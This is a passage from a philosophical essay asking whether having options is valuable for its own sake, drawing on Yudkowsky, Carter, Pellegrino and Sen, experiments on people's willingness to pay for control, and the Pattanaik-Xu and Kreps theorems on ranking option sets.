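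The numbers also help explain Yudkowsky's charge against Mijic that turning means into ends counts expected utilities twice. Suppose the stallholder sees that waiting is worth 5 more than ordering today, and for that reason gives having the choice a final value of 5. She now rates waiting at 15, with 10 for the earnings and 5 for the choice, and will pay up to 10 to wait. If her supplier charges 8 for late orders, she will pay it and be left with 2, when she could have expected 5 by ordering today. The 10 already included the usefulness of the choice, because the choice lets her earn 10 rather than 5. Someone with a separate reason to care about choice would not be making this mistake, and might think having the choice was worth the lost earnings.

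The mistake is easy to make because a planner has to rate the positions on the way to its goals. It rates each by the utility it can expect to reach from there, so positions with many options often get high ratings. These ratings look like the utilities of final outcomes because both are numbers. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* compares them to wind speed and temperature, which are also written as numbers but are different quantities. An agent confuses the two if it adds a position's rating to the utility of the outcomes that position leads to.

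### A stronger and a weaker conclusion

Options can be a final goal, though critics of options might want to conclude that they cannot. In Yudkowsky's model, a utility function can give any number to any outcome. If an engineer could build a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach, they could also build one whose only goal was to have as many options as possible. The artificial agents in the experiments Cannell described, which ran on approximations of empowerment, already come close to this. Evolution has also turned means to reproduction, such as food and status, into things that people want directly. A chain of purposes may stop anywhere, even where most of us would want it to continue. A pure option-maximiser might never use its options, which is a reason not to build one but does not show that nobody could.

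The stronger conclusion also fails as a claim about what is good. Critics support it by asking "options for what?", but they could ask the same about happiness. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is finally good, will answer that happiness is for nothing further, and that being a final value means exactly this. A defender of options can give the same answer. The question feels more natural about options because every option is an option to do something. This makes it reasonable to ask for an explanation, but it does not settle whether the value lies in having the option or in what it is an option to do.

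A weaker conclusion still holds: the usual grounds for valuing options do not support valuing them for their own sake. In the cases of the refundable ticket, the hospital and the uncleared forest, a possible use explains all the value that the example gives us reason to believe in. More examples of the same kind would not change this, and neither would showing that options are useful to every agent.

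The weaker conclusion is most serious for Mijic's proposal, because his main reason for making certain means final values was that they are useful to nearly all agents. It is less serious for someone who values choice on other grounds, such as the value of freedom in itself.

An agent that values options only as means even has a reason not to start valuing them as ends. The change would be a loss by its present standards, because it would later give up things it now wants in order to have more options, as the stallholder did with her late order. Agents with limited foresight are an exception. People who want food directly probably eat better than they would if they had to work out the benefits of each meal, and someone who is bad at predicting what she will need may likewise do better if she simply likes having options. But the usefulness of this attitude does not support the claim that options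 are finally good.

### Two invalid steps

The usefulness of options does not show that they are only useful, though critics may make this inference. A man who cycles to work because it is cheap may also love cycling. The regress argument concludes that people rightly value something other than options for its own sake, which is compatible with their valuing options for their own sake as well. To exclude that, a critic would have to strengthen the first premise to say that options are valuable *only* for what people can do with them. The second premise does not help, because something that gets value from what it leads to may also have value of its own. The two sides disagree about whether the stronger first premise is true, so the critic needs an argument for it.

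The story of the car keys suggests a way to look for one. We can imagine taking away every use of an option and ask whether we would still want it. We clearly would not want the keys, but the answer is less clear for freedom. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes someone who defends gun rights partly for the sake of freedom, and says that freedom might be a terminal value for this person or another instrumental one. He thinks hypothetical questions can often reveal where our values come from, but warns that they can also mislead us, because nobody has a complete record of which of their values depend on which others.

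Options are an especially hard case for this method. We have to imagine being certain that an option will never be of any use, and in real life we are almost never certain of that. If we still want the option, we may be failing to imagine the certainty. If we do not want it, we may be thinking of a trivial option, such as a thirtieth brand of toothpaste, but we would feel differently about being free to leave a country where we were happy to stay.

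Defenders of options may make the opposite mistake and move from "everyone wants options" to "options are what everyone finally wants". Critics find a similar fallacy in Aristotle. In both cases, the premise allows people to have different final ends, but the conclusion gives everyone the same one. If we use the branching trees from *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, agents with different goals have different goods at the top of their trees. Options appear low on nearly all the trees because they help agents reach almost anything higher up, but that is no reason to expect them at the top of any tree.

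Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about whether people's moral views will converge, makes a similar point about actual human values. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. This doesn't show that people already share most of their deepest values, because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for a wide variety of goals, and people would agree about them even if their final values were far apart. Forethought therefore expects only very limited kinds of agreement in the future. Autonomy is close to having options, and its popularity is weak evidence that people value it for its own sake.

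"Everyone wants options" is not strictly true either. Yudkowsky pointed out that for any button, however attractive, there could be a mind whose goal is not to press it. Mijic's standard is therefore how many minds want a thing, and he preferred it for its objectivity. Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary species, the Pebblesorters, who care only that heaps of pebbles contain a prime number of pebbles. If they learn that 91 is 7 times 13, they will stop wanting heaps of 91. They are responding to an objective fact, but the rest of us do not see why it should matter. The number of minds that want options is an objective fact in the same sense, but so is the amount of health in a region, once we have defined health precisely. Objectivity therefore gives no reason to prefer options to health as a final value.

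## Whether having options can be good in itself

The regress argument does not rule out that a chain of purposes ends with having options. To show that it should end there, a defender has to find something good about having options besides what they lead to. She also has to distinguish having options from choosing among them. A woman with ten novels on her shelf has ten options all evening, but she chooses only when she takes one down. Several well-known arguments for the value of options are actually about the value of choosing, or of what the choice leads to.

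### Purposes without a fixed end

A more radical reply is that purposes need no ultimate end. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought of value judgements as tools for solving practical problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, the standard objection is that Dewey can tell us only how good things are as means, and that without an ultimate end to measure them against, he faces an infinite regress. Dewey answered that people work out the worth of ends and means in light of each other, rather than settling on an end first and then looking for means to it.

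Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a fall would injure her badly, so she decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. If she then notices a hungry-looking bear on the far side, she has another reason not to cross. Getting to the lake was her end only until she learned what it would require and what would follow.

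An obvious objection is that she would not have given up the lake unless she already cared about staying unhurt. Dewey granted this. He wrote that judgement finds its limit in "the brute act of holding something dear". But people can later question what they hold dear, and even within one decision they have to work out how much each thing matters. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may care more about style when he needs a suit for a job interview.

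If Dewey is right, deliberation always stops somewhere, but no stopping place is permanent. A critic therefore cannot insist on tracing the value of options back to something whose value never changes. But this does not make options a final value. Dewey denied that anything has value regardless of context, so he would have rejected the claim that more options are always better. His account also gives another reason why options are useful, since a walker who may discover that the lake is not worth the risk is better off with somewhere else to go.

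In 1965 Monroe Beardsley compared the regress argument with the argument that the universe must have had a first cause. Even if every event has an earlier cause, there need not have been a first one, and every good thing might likewise owe its value to some further thing. The natural reply is that such value is like borrowed money. If each person in a line has only what the next person lent him, it is hard to see how any money got into the line. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, thinks the regress shows that we cannot do without the *idea* of intrinsic value when we think about morality, but she does not claim it proves that anything has such value.

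Beardsley's point would leave critics of options unable to prove that something else is finally valuable. It would also do little to help those who think options are finally valuable, because if chains of purposes have no end, options can't be at the end of them.

### Final value that comes from usefulness

In a 1998 article, Shelly Kagan gave Lincoln's pen as an example of something valuable for its own sake because of its history. He argued that a thing's usefulness can also help make it valuable for its own sake, and Dale Dorsey defended a similar view in 2012. A retired engineer, for example, might be glad that people can reach the hospital by a bridge she designed, but also value having built something that useful. The same bridge would have been a lesser achievement in a place where nobody ever needed to cross. The bridge's usefulness helps explain why the achievement is worth having,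 and the achievement is not a means to anything.

If options could get final value in this way, that value would be limited. Options are useful only if something else is worth having or doing. If nothing else were good, they would have no final value, so they could not be the only final value. Anyone who, like Mijic, thinks that widely shared means need no further purpose therefore could not use this argument. Options that could never serve any purpose would also have no final value, so the argument would not show that options are valuable regardless of what the options are.

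We also risk counting usefulness twice, as the stallholder did when she paid too much for a late order. In the engineer's case we have some reason to think there is a further value, because building the bridge took skill and effort. But people have many of their options through inheritance or luck, and it is less clear what is admirable about that. Anyone who defends the final value of having options still has to say what is good about it apart from its results. The philosophers who have tried hardest to do this were writing about freedom.

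### Carter on freedom as such

In his 1999 book on measuring freedom, Ian Carter distinguished the specific value of freedom from its non-specific value. The freedom to practise a religion has specific value if practising a religion is worthwhile, or leads to something that is. Freedom has non-specific value if some of its value does not depend on what a person is free to do. In an interview, Carter and Costella's *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he said that people care how *much* freedom they have because freedom has non-specific value. If only specific value mattered, it would be enough to list a person's freedoms and say what each is good for.

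Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka hold that particular freedoms matter, such as freedom of speech, conscience and assembly, but that freedom as such has no value. They think these particular freedoms matter because people need them to live good lives, or because the state must protect them to show everyone equal concern and respect. Some theorists count a person as freer the more valuable her options are. Carter agrees with Dworkin and Kymlicka that if freedom means this, we could stop talking about freedom and talk directly about the values of the options. He thinks they went wrong by considering only that way of measuring freedom.

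Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out four arguments that Carter gives for non-specific value:

- A prisoner whom the authorities suddenly release is overjoyed. We can explain this by his wanting to be free, without supposing that there is some particular thing he now looks forward to doing.
- People's aims change, and they cannot be sure what they will want later. If they have plenty of freedom now, they will be able to pursue their aims, whatever those turn out to be.
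- Liberals want the state to be neutral between different ideas of a good life, so they are in no position to say which freedoms are the valuable ones.
- An autonomous person takes risks, sticks to principles, makes sacrifices and admits mistakes. Almost any action could figure in such behaviour, so autonomy requires freedom in general and not only a few chosen freedoms.

The argument from uncertain aims is the easiest to check with numbers. Suppose a student will need one of twenty languages for her first job, each equally likely, and that being able to learn it in time is worth 10 to her. If her college offers k of the twenty, the value of the courses to her is

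$$10 \times \frac{k}{20} = \frac{k}{2}$$

While she doesn't know which language the job requires, each additional course is worth half a unit, whichever language it is in, so the courses have non-specific value in Carter's sense. Once she learns that the job requires Polish, the Polish course is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing, because they were valuable only as courses she might have needed. Cote makes the same point about money, which people want without knowing what they will spend it on, although nobody thinks this makes it good in itself. The argument from ignorance therefore shows only that freedom has non-specific instrumental value. To show that freedom also has final value, Carter would need a reason for her to want the other nineteen courses even after she learns that the job requires Polish.

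The released prisoner may seem to value having options for its own sake, but he too expects to find things worth doing outside, even if he has not thought of any yet. He may also be glad to be rid of the guards. The argument from neutrality concerns what a government may assume about its citizens. A government that gives poor people cash because it does not want to decide what they need is not treating cash as a final value.

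The argument from autonomy is different, because it treats freedom as part of autonomy rather than a cause of it. Being free to do otherwise is part of what it is to take a risk or stick to a principle. But what is necessary for a good thing need not be good itself. Chess requires a rule about how bishops move, but people can love chess without loving that rule. So if autonomy is good, we still have to ask how much of its goodness belongs to the options.

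### Two communists and three lives

One way to test whether having options is good in itself is to compare two people who do the same thing but have different options. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, imagines two contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, agrees with everything the Party teaches, and has no option except to be a communist. Rose lives in New York and spends her free time on propaganda for the Communist Party, though she could do nine other things instead. In the example, being a communist is valuable for both of them because it is what they want, and Rose's nine other options are worth nothing. Many people will still think Rose has the better life. Since the two lives differ only in the number of options, having more options seems to add some value of its own.

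This is a better argument for final value than the one from ignorance, since Rose knows what she wants and will never use the other options. Pellegrino presents it but rejects it by comparing three more lives. Ludwig's family put him in front of a piano before he could understand what it was, and he became a fine pianist without ever considering another life. Franz, the son of poor peasants, came to music late, chose it, and became an acclaimed violinist. Wolfgang freely took up one odd venture after another, failed at them all, and now lives pointlessly on welfare. If freedom determined the value of a life, Wolfgang's would be as good as Franz's and better than Ludwig's. Pellegrino finds it far more plausible that Franz's life is the best and Wolfgang's the worst.

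However, this counts only against someone who thinks freedom is all that matters. Carter says that specific and non-specific value both matter, and someone who adds them together can agree with Pellegrino's ranking. Franz has both music and freedom, while Ludwig has only music and Wolfgang has only freedom, and music may be worth more than freedom.

Adding them together leads to another difficulty, which Pellegrino calls the liberal repugnant conclusion. Suppose an option set is worth as much as its best option, plus 0.1 for every option after the first. A person whose single option is worth 10 then has a set worth 10, while someone with 102 worthless options has a set worth 0 + 101 × 0.1 = 10.1. Any set of good options is worth less than some larger set of worthless ones. A defender can avoid this by saying that the value of additional options levels off. If it never exceeds 5, for example,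 no number of worthless options can outweigh an option worth 10. But then someone who already has many options gains almost no final value from having more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make the growth of options the aim of everything.

Pellegrino prefers to treat freedom as a condition of value, with no value of its own. He supports this with the case of Dick, who works out what is right and then does the opposite because he enjoys it. Enjoyment is usually good, but Dick's makes his conduct worse. A feature can therefore change the value of a whole without adding a fixed amount to it. Rose's politics may be worth more than Vasilij's because she could have left the Party, even though being able to leave was not a separate good in her life. On this view, the good thing is a freely chosen life, and options matter because a life cannot be freely chosen without them.

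### Having options and choosing among them

Thomas Hurka explains why it might matter that Rose could have done something else. In a 1987 article, he argued that someone who picks one of ten options is responsible for more than someone who does the same thing because she has to, since the first person also turns down the other nine. If it is good to be an agent, someone who makes a difference to how things go, then it is good to have made more of these differences. Cote defends a later version of the argument, in which a free person has a special standing to say that this is how she has chosen to live.

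Amartya Sen gives a similar example about fasting. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the first could eat and has decided not to, while the second has no food. Sen concluded that we should include people's alternatives when we describe what they do, and count "choosing not to eat" as different from "not eating".

In both arguments, the rejected options are more than means. A traveller no longer needs her ticket once she has arrived, but someone who fasts for a week must keep the option of eating throughout, or it stops being a fast. Even so, the value is in the choosing. A starving person who doesn't know there is a full larder in the house has the option of eating, in the sense that he could eat if he chose to, but he is not fasting. Similarly, someone can't turn down nine careers she has never heard of. Sen's case also depends on the option of eating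 in particular. If we gave the starving person the option of learning to juggle, he would have more options but would still be starving rather than fasting.

John Stuart Mill also argued that choosing is valuable because people exercise judgement, perception and even moral preference only when they make choices. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* disputes this, because exercising one's reason is a mental activity that slaves can do without having free choice. A slave can think carefully about what he would do if his life were his own. Perhaps Mill could reply that people think less carefully when nothing depends on it, but then the options would be valuable as a means to better thinking.

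Gerald Dworkin asked in 1982 whether more choice is always better than less, and gave several reasons to doubt it. Choosing takes time and information. When people could have done otherwise, others may hold them responsible for the result or press them to choose differently. Sometimes lacking an option protects people, as when robbers leave a shop assistant alone because he cannot open the safe. Options could still have final value despite these problems, since something good in itself can have bad effects.

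It is harder to answer his further point that if choice is good in itself, it must sometimes be better to choose among things one wants less than to get what one wants most. Suppose a woman can either take a holiday her employer has picked, which she rates at 9, or choose between two others she rates at 8 and 7. If choosing is worth 2 to her for its own sake, she should choose for herself, because 8 + 2 is more than 9. Following Hurka, Cote accepts this consequence, arguing that a life of one's own making is worth sometimes not getting what one wants. This is persuasive about careers and marriages. Many people would rather choose their own spouse than marry someone slightly better suited whom a computer had selected. It is much less persuasive about holidays, and hardly at all about toothpaste. If having options were valuable in itself, it would be odd for that value to depend so much on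 what the options are about.

### Adding options that nobody should take

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues against the idea that choice is good in itself by listing five conditions that such value would have to meet. One is that a choice has some intrinsic value if rational people may disagree about which option is best. Another is that the value does not increase when someone adds an option that every rational person must like less than the existing ones.

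Cote restates the argument for this last condition with oranges. Suppose you can have one orange, and then someone offers you a choice between it and two perfect duplicates. Gustafsson thinks you have gained nothing of intrinsic value, because the oranges do not differ in any way it would be rational to care about. Next, one of the duplicates rots and the other dries out. You still have three options, but two are now worse, so your freedom cannot have become more valuable. A choice between a good orange and two bad ones is therefore no better in itself than having the good orange alone.

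Cote disagrees with both steps. Even with three identical oranges, he says, you decide which one you eat, and being responsible for this tiny difference has a tiny value. Once two of them have spoiled, much more depends on your choice, so you are responsible for more. This is true even though only a fool would eat a rotten one, because people often choose irrationally, and someone can be proud of not having done so. Cote also quotes the narrator of Dostoyevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who insists that people want independent choice, whatever they must give up for it and wherever it may lead.

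The reply is consistent but has a strange result. Cote seems committed to saying that a person's freedom becomes more valuable in itself when two of her three oranges spoil, because the three are now less alike. He could add that she is worse off overall, and he holds that poor options do less to make us responsible, which would keep the gain small. But little here would persuade someone who doubts that there is any gain. Cote gives a good reason to care about being responsible for one's life, but the orange example shows that this is very different from caring about every addition to an option set.

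### Power that needs other aims

Bernard Reginster's 2006 reading of Nietzsche falls between treating power as a mere means and treating it as the only thing that matters. Reginster takes Nietzsche's "will to power" to be a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some other aim, rather than a desire to dominate others, as many readers have taken it. A climber, for example, wants to reach the summit and also wants reaching it to be hard, so she would refuse a helicopter ride to the top. She wants to overcome the difficulty for its own sake and not as a means to the summit, since there are easier means.

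However, a person cannot have only the desire to overcome obstacles. She faces no obstacles unless she is trying to do something, so she must first have some other aim. The desire also cannot be satisfied for long. Once she has climbed a mountain, she has nothing left to overcome there and has to look for a harder one.

Power in Reginster's sense requires that people *want* other things, but they can want them for the sake of the struggle. The climber may not think that standing on a summit is worth anything in itself. Chess players try hard to achieve checkmate, and few of them believe that it is valuable in itself. So even though power needs other aims, it does not follow that the final value must lie in those aims, as a critic using the regress argument might claim.

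But this kind of power consists in doing something difficult, whereas a person can have a wide range of options while sitting still. The two can conflict. Someone who could reach any outcome at once, with no effort, would have all the options she could want but no resistance to overcome. She could make difficulties for herself, by climbing without the helicopter, but then she would be setting aside some of her options. So Reginster's Nietzsche supports the view that using power against obstacles has final value, but gives no reason to value having many options that nobody uses.

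### What people will pay for a choice

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people care about options beyond their usefulness. In 2004, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely published a set of experiments in which people played a computer game with three doors. Behind each door was a room where every click earned a small sum. Players had a limited number of clicks and used one each time they changed rooms. The rooms paid about the same on average, so there was little to gain from moving around. In one version, a door that a player neglected shrank and eventually disappeared. These players kept going back to save the doors, and by Ariely's later account they earned about 15 per cent less than players whose doors stayed open.

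The players whose doors stayed open also had three options, but did not pay to visit them. This suggests that the other group paid because people dislike losing options, much as they dislike other losses, and not because it valued having three options.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published a more careful test in 2014. Each participant in the leading role had the right to make a decision about a project and could either keep that right or hand it over to a partner. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The participant had to state the lowest effort from the partner at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each alternative was in effect a lottery with known prizes and probabilities.

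Later the experimenters offered her the two lotteries again, with no decision to make, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each. If she had cared only about the payoffs, she would have put the same price on both. On average, people priced the lottery that came from handing over the decision about 17 per cent higher. They had held out for better terms before giving up control, so control itself must have been worth something to them. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the result, because the experimenters compared each person's choices with that person's own prices for the lotteries.

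Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot found a similar reluctance in 2017. Their participants repeatedly chose between two shapes to win money or avoid losing it, and could let an adviser choose for them. They kept the choice for themselves more often than was good for their earnings, whether they stood to gain or lose. The reluctance remained after the researchers allowed for how well participants thought they were doing, so overconfidence alone did not explain it. The participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

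None of these experiments varied only the number of options, so they are better evidence that people value deciding than that they value having more options. A later experiment by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel raises doubt about whether people value even deciding itself. They tried to separate three reasons for wanting the right to decide: freedom to determine one's own outcome, power over someone else's outcome, and freedom from other people's interference in one's own. The wish to avoid interference was the strongest. A person with this wish might be just as happy if a coin decided for her, as long as no other person did.

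Even if better experiments showed that nearly everyone values having options for its own sake, it would be a further question whether they are right to. Mill argued that the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, and that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is likewise that people desire it. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that "visible" means that people *can* see a thing, while "desirable" means that they *ought* to desire it. The fact that people pay for control gives us some reason to look for a value there, but people can be wrong about what is valuable for its own sake, as a miser is about money. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* makes a similar point about autonomy, arguing that the values that might explain why we do not like others to choose for us do not commit us to thinking that people should make their own choices even when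 they consider others more capable of getting good results for them.

Dewey advised acting on a value judgement and seeing whether one still accepts it after living with the consequences. A player who learns that keeping doors open cost her 15 per cent of her winnings will probably let them close next time. But someone who learns that she would have earned more in the career her parents had picked for her may not regret choosing her own.

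## Whether options can be counted without ranking outcomes

Even if having options is finally good, we need a way to tell when one person has more of this good than another. Otherwise "keep as many options open as you can" gives no guidance to someone who must give up some options to keep others, and no engineer could build it into a machine. The obvious method is to count options. This seems to let a defender avoid the question "options for what?", since she can count them without saying which are any good.

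### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. According to Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, their main concern was the intrinsic value of freedom rather than its usefulness. They started from three assumptions, or axioms:

- Indifference between sets of one: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
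- Strict monotonicity: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option from both, does not change how they compare.

Someone with only one option has no choice, whether that option is excellent or terrible. This supports the first axiom, which may look strange because some single options are much better than others.

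Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms. On this ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of the same size offer equal freedom. They called this a "naive principle", although they found each axiom plausible.

The proof for sets of two options is short. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be four different options, and let ~ mean "offers as much freedom as".

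1. By indifference, {a} ~ {c}. Adding *b* to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}, by independence.
2. By indifference, {b} ~ {d}. Adding *c* to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}, by independence.
3. Since {a, b} and {c, d} each offer as much freedom as {b, c}, it follows that {a, b} ~ {c, d}.

If the two sets share an option, one step is enough. For {a, b} and {a, d}, we add *a* to both sides of {b} ~ {d}. Strict monotonicity is needed only to compare sets of different sizes. It implies that {b, c} is better than {b}, and adding *a* to both makes {a, b, c} better than {a, b}. Larger sets can be compared in the same way, adding one option at a time.

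Foster shows that weakening the axioms does little to avoid this result. If we let an additional option leave freedom unchanged, the axioms allow one other ranking, on which all sets offer equal freedom. If we also weaken independence, so that adding the same option to two sets may turn a difference between them into a tie, the axioms also allow us to count options up to some ceiling, such as five, and ignore any more. A ceiling might appeal to someone who doubts that a thirtieth brand of toothpaste adds anything, but every option below it still counts the same. Foster concludes that indifference between sets of one option is the key axiom. Once we accept it, even weak versions of the others prevent us from considering what the options are.

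### Buses, terrible options and traffic lights

Suppose Ann can get to work only by train and Ben only by a red bus. By the first axiom, they have equal freedom. A company then introduces a blue bus that both can take, with the same route and timetable as the red one. By independence, they still have equal freedom. But Ann can now choose between a train and a bus, while Ben can choose only between two buses that differ in colour. Most people would say that Ann has more choice.

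Counting options also requires deciding which differences between actions make them different options. If a bus has forty seats, taking seat 12 and taking seat 13 are different actions, so Ben could claim to have had forty options before the blue bus arrived.

Amartya Sen compared three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" with three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal". If freedom is measured by counting options, the two sets offer the same amount. A defender of counting can accept this and still say that the first set is better because its options are better. Carter can give this reply, since he thinks that specific and non-specific value both matter, but someone who thinks that having options is the only final good cannot. If both sets lead to equally many options later, she has no reason to prefer the first.

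In 1979, Charles Taylor compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Tirana, the Albanian capital, probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Most Londoners had to stop at traffic lights every day, whereas only a minority worshipped in public, and mostly once a week. If we only count the acts each restriction prevents, traffic lights are more restrictive than a ban on public worship would be, and Albania might count as the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd because, in his view, religious liberty matters more, since religion is more important in people's lives than driving through a junction without stopping.

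Someone who favours counting could reply that Taylor has counted badly. A red light delays a driver for a minute, while a ban on worship lasts for years, and a government that enforces such a ban also has to stop people from meeting, teaching and printing books. On a careful count, London might well turn out to be freer. But we condemn the ban without waiting for the count, and if London's traffic lights did turn out to prevent more acts, few people would change their minds about which place was freer.

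### Three ways to improve on counting

One proposal is to measure how varied the options are. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed a method for valuing sets of species that also works for sets of options. We list the attributes that options can have and give each attribute a value. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one of its members has. If λₖ is the value of attribute *k*, the diversity of a set A is

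$$D(A) = \sum_{k \text{ present in } A} \lambda_k$$

Suppose being a train and being a bus are worth 5 each, and being red and being blue are worth 0.1 each. Ben's red bus and blue bus have a diversity of 5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5.2, because being a bus counts only once. Ann's train and blue bus have a diversity of 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that she has more choice, but only because we decided that colour hardly matters. Someone who photographs buses might value each colour at 5 and being a train at 0.1, which would make Ben's set more diverse.

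So this method requires a view about which differences matter, but not about which outcomes are good, since three terrible options can differ from one another as much as three excellent ones. For the same reason, diversity does not help with Sen's example unless the values of the attributes also reflect how good the options are.

Other economists judge a set of options by the preferences a person might reasonably have. In Foster's version, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every preference in some collection. His example is Jill, a new graduate who has more freedom if she can choose between teaching and civil engineering than if only one is open to her, because she might turn out to prefer either. This method also gives the answer Sen wanted if no reasonable person prefers a dismal option to a wonderful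 one. It explains Taylor's judgement too, since many reasonable people strongly want to practise a religion.

The comparison depends on which preferences the collection includes. If it contains only one, a set is as good as its best option and the others add nothing. If it contains every possible preference, including preferences for dismal options over wonderful ones, we can conclude only that a set offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains. Where neither set contains the other, Foster considers counting each set's options together with any outside options that no preference in the collection ranks above all of them. If every preference is allowed, no outside option qualifies, so this method simply counts the options in each set. To get a more sensible answer, we have to exclude some preferences as unreasonable, which requires a view about which outcomes matter.

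The method also values options as a critic of their final value might, for what the chooser may want. Another of Foster's characters, Kamala, wants films with a lot of dancing on some evenings and films with a lot of fighting on others. If she has one film of each kind, adding a film with a moderate amount of both gives her no more freedom by this method, because she will know her mood when she chooses and will never pick the compromise. Someone who thinks that having options is good in itself has no obvious reason to agree that the extra film adds nothing.

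Carter proposed measuring the physical extent of the actions open to a person, meaning how much they could move themselves and other things through space and time. This helps with the buses, since Ben's body would follow the same path in either one, and it doesn't require us to rank outcomes or decide which preferences are reasonable. But people care a great deal about some small movements and hardly at all about some large ones. A voter chooses between boxes a few centimetres apart, while someone in an empty car park can walk a hundred metres in any direction. Counting the effects of the vote would help only if those effects were physically large, and elections matter for other reasons.

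Carter can answer that he is measuring how much freedom people have, and that voting's importance is part of its specific value. So his measure doesn't need a view about which outcomes matter. But someone who thinks that options are finally good still has to explain why this quantity, which a larger car park would increase, is worth having for its own sake.

### Kreps on flexibility

A theorem about uncertain tastes shows another connection between counting options and wanting outcomes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one option from it later. For example, a woman booking a table for Saturday may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak. If she knew which she would want on Saturday, a restaurant that served only that dish would be just as good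 for her.

Kreps considered a person who can rank all the sets that can be made from a finite list of options, without contradicting herself. He assumed that she rates every set at least as highly as any part of it. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a set is worth nothing to her, adding them is still worth nothing after the set has grown in other ways. If soup adds nothing to a menu of fish, for instance, it adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak. Kreps proved that whenever a ranking meets these conditions, we can find a list of possible future tastes *s*, and a number uₛ(x) for the worth of each option *x* under each taste, such that she always prefers the set with the higher value of

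$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

To value a set of options, we take the value of the best option for each taste and add these values up. The values can already include how likely each taste is. Suppose a diner may be in the mood for fish or for steak. If the mood is for fish, fish is worth 6 and steak 2. If it is for steak, fish is worth 1 and steak 5. A menu with only fish is then worth 6 + 1 = 7, a menu with only steak 2 + 5 = 7, and a menu with both 6 + 5 = 11.

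Simple counting is a special case of this formula. For each option *x* on the list, imagine a taste under which the person wants only *x*, so that *x* is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Under this taste, the best payoff from a set A is 1 if A contains *x*, and 0 if it does not. Adding up over all the tastes gives

$$V(A) = \sum_{x} \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in } A \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is not in } A \end{cases} \; = \; \text{the number of options in } A$$

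If the list has *n* options and each taste has a probability of 1/*n*, a set's expected payoff is its size divided by *n*. Simple counting therefore ranks sets exactly as someone would who was equally likely to want any one of the options and would have no use for the rest. The student who was equally likely to need each of twenty languages was in this position, and she valued her college's courses by their number.

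Nehring and Puppe's diversity measure fits the formula too. Instead of a taste for each option, we imagine a taste for each attribute *k*, under which options with that attribute are worth λₖ and all others are worth 0. The best payoff from a set under that taste is λₖ if any option in the set has the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Adding these payoffs across all tastes gives the measure. Someone who values a set for its diversity therefore chooses like someone who will want a single attribute but does not yet know which.

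These hidden tastes help explain why simple counting gives odd results in Sen's example. Counting ranks the sets as a person would if she thought she was as likely to want the dismal option as the wonderful one.

### What choices among option sets can show

Suppose Iris and Joan always pick the larger of two option sets. Iris thinks having options is good in itself. Joan cares only about getting what she will want, and thinks she is equally likely to want any of the options. Someone who sees only their choices can't tell which of them values options finally.

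An observer could not work out what Joan expects either. Suppose instead that she thinks every possible ranking of the options is equally likely to be her own. Her payoff from an option is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If there are three options, a set of one has an expected payoff of 2. With a set of two, she gets her favourite two times out of three and her second choice otherwise, so her expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, or about 2.67. With all three she gets 3. She still prefers larger sets, although each additional option adds less to her expected payoff than the one before. Foster derives this second way of arriving at simple counting from a proposal by Kenneth Arrow, who measured freedom by the expected payoff from the best option in a set.

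Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that models like Kreps's cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. If she has a 1/2 chance of having a taste under which fish is worth 2, that taste adds as much to a set's total value as one with a 1/4 chance under which fish is worth 4. Sadowski separates the two by observing how a person's choices among sets vary with the information she has. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people choose among a richer collection of sets, and showed that these choices determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes. But they showed only that the person acts *as if* she had beliefs about those tastes, not that such beliefs are her reason for wanting a larger set.

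Kreps's formula fits any ranking of option sets that meets his conditions, whatever the person's reasons for it, so a critic cannot use its fit with Iris's choices to argue that she must secretly want outcomes. Defenders also cannot prove that people value options for their own sake just by showing that they prefer larger sets.

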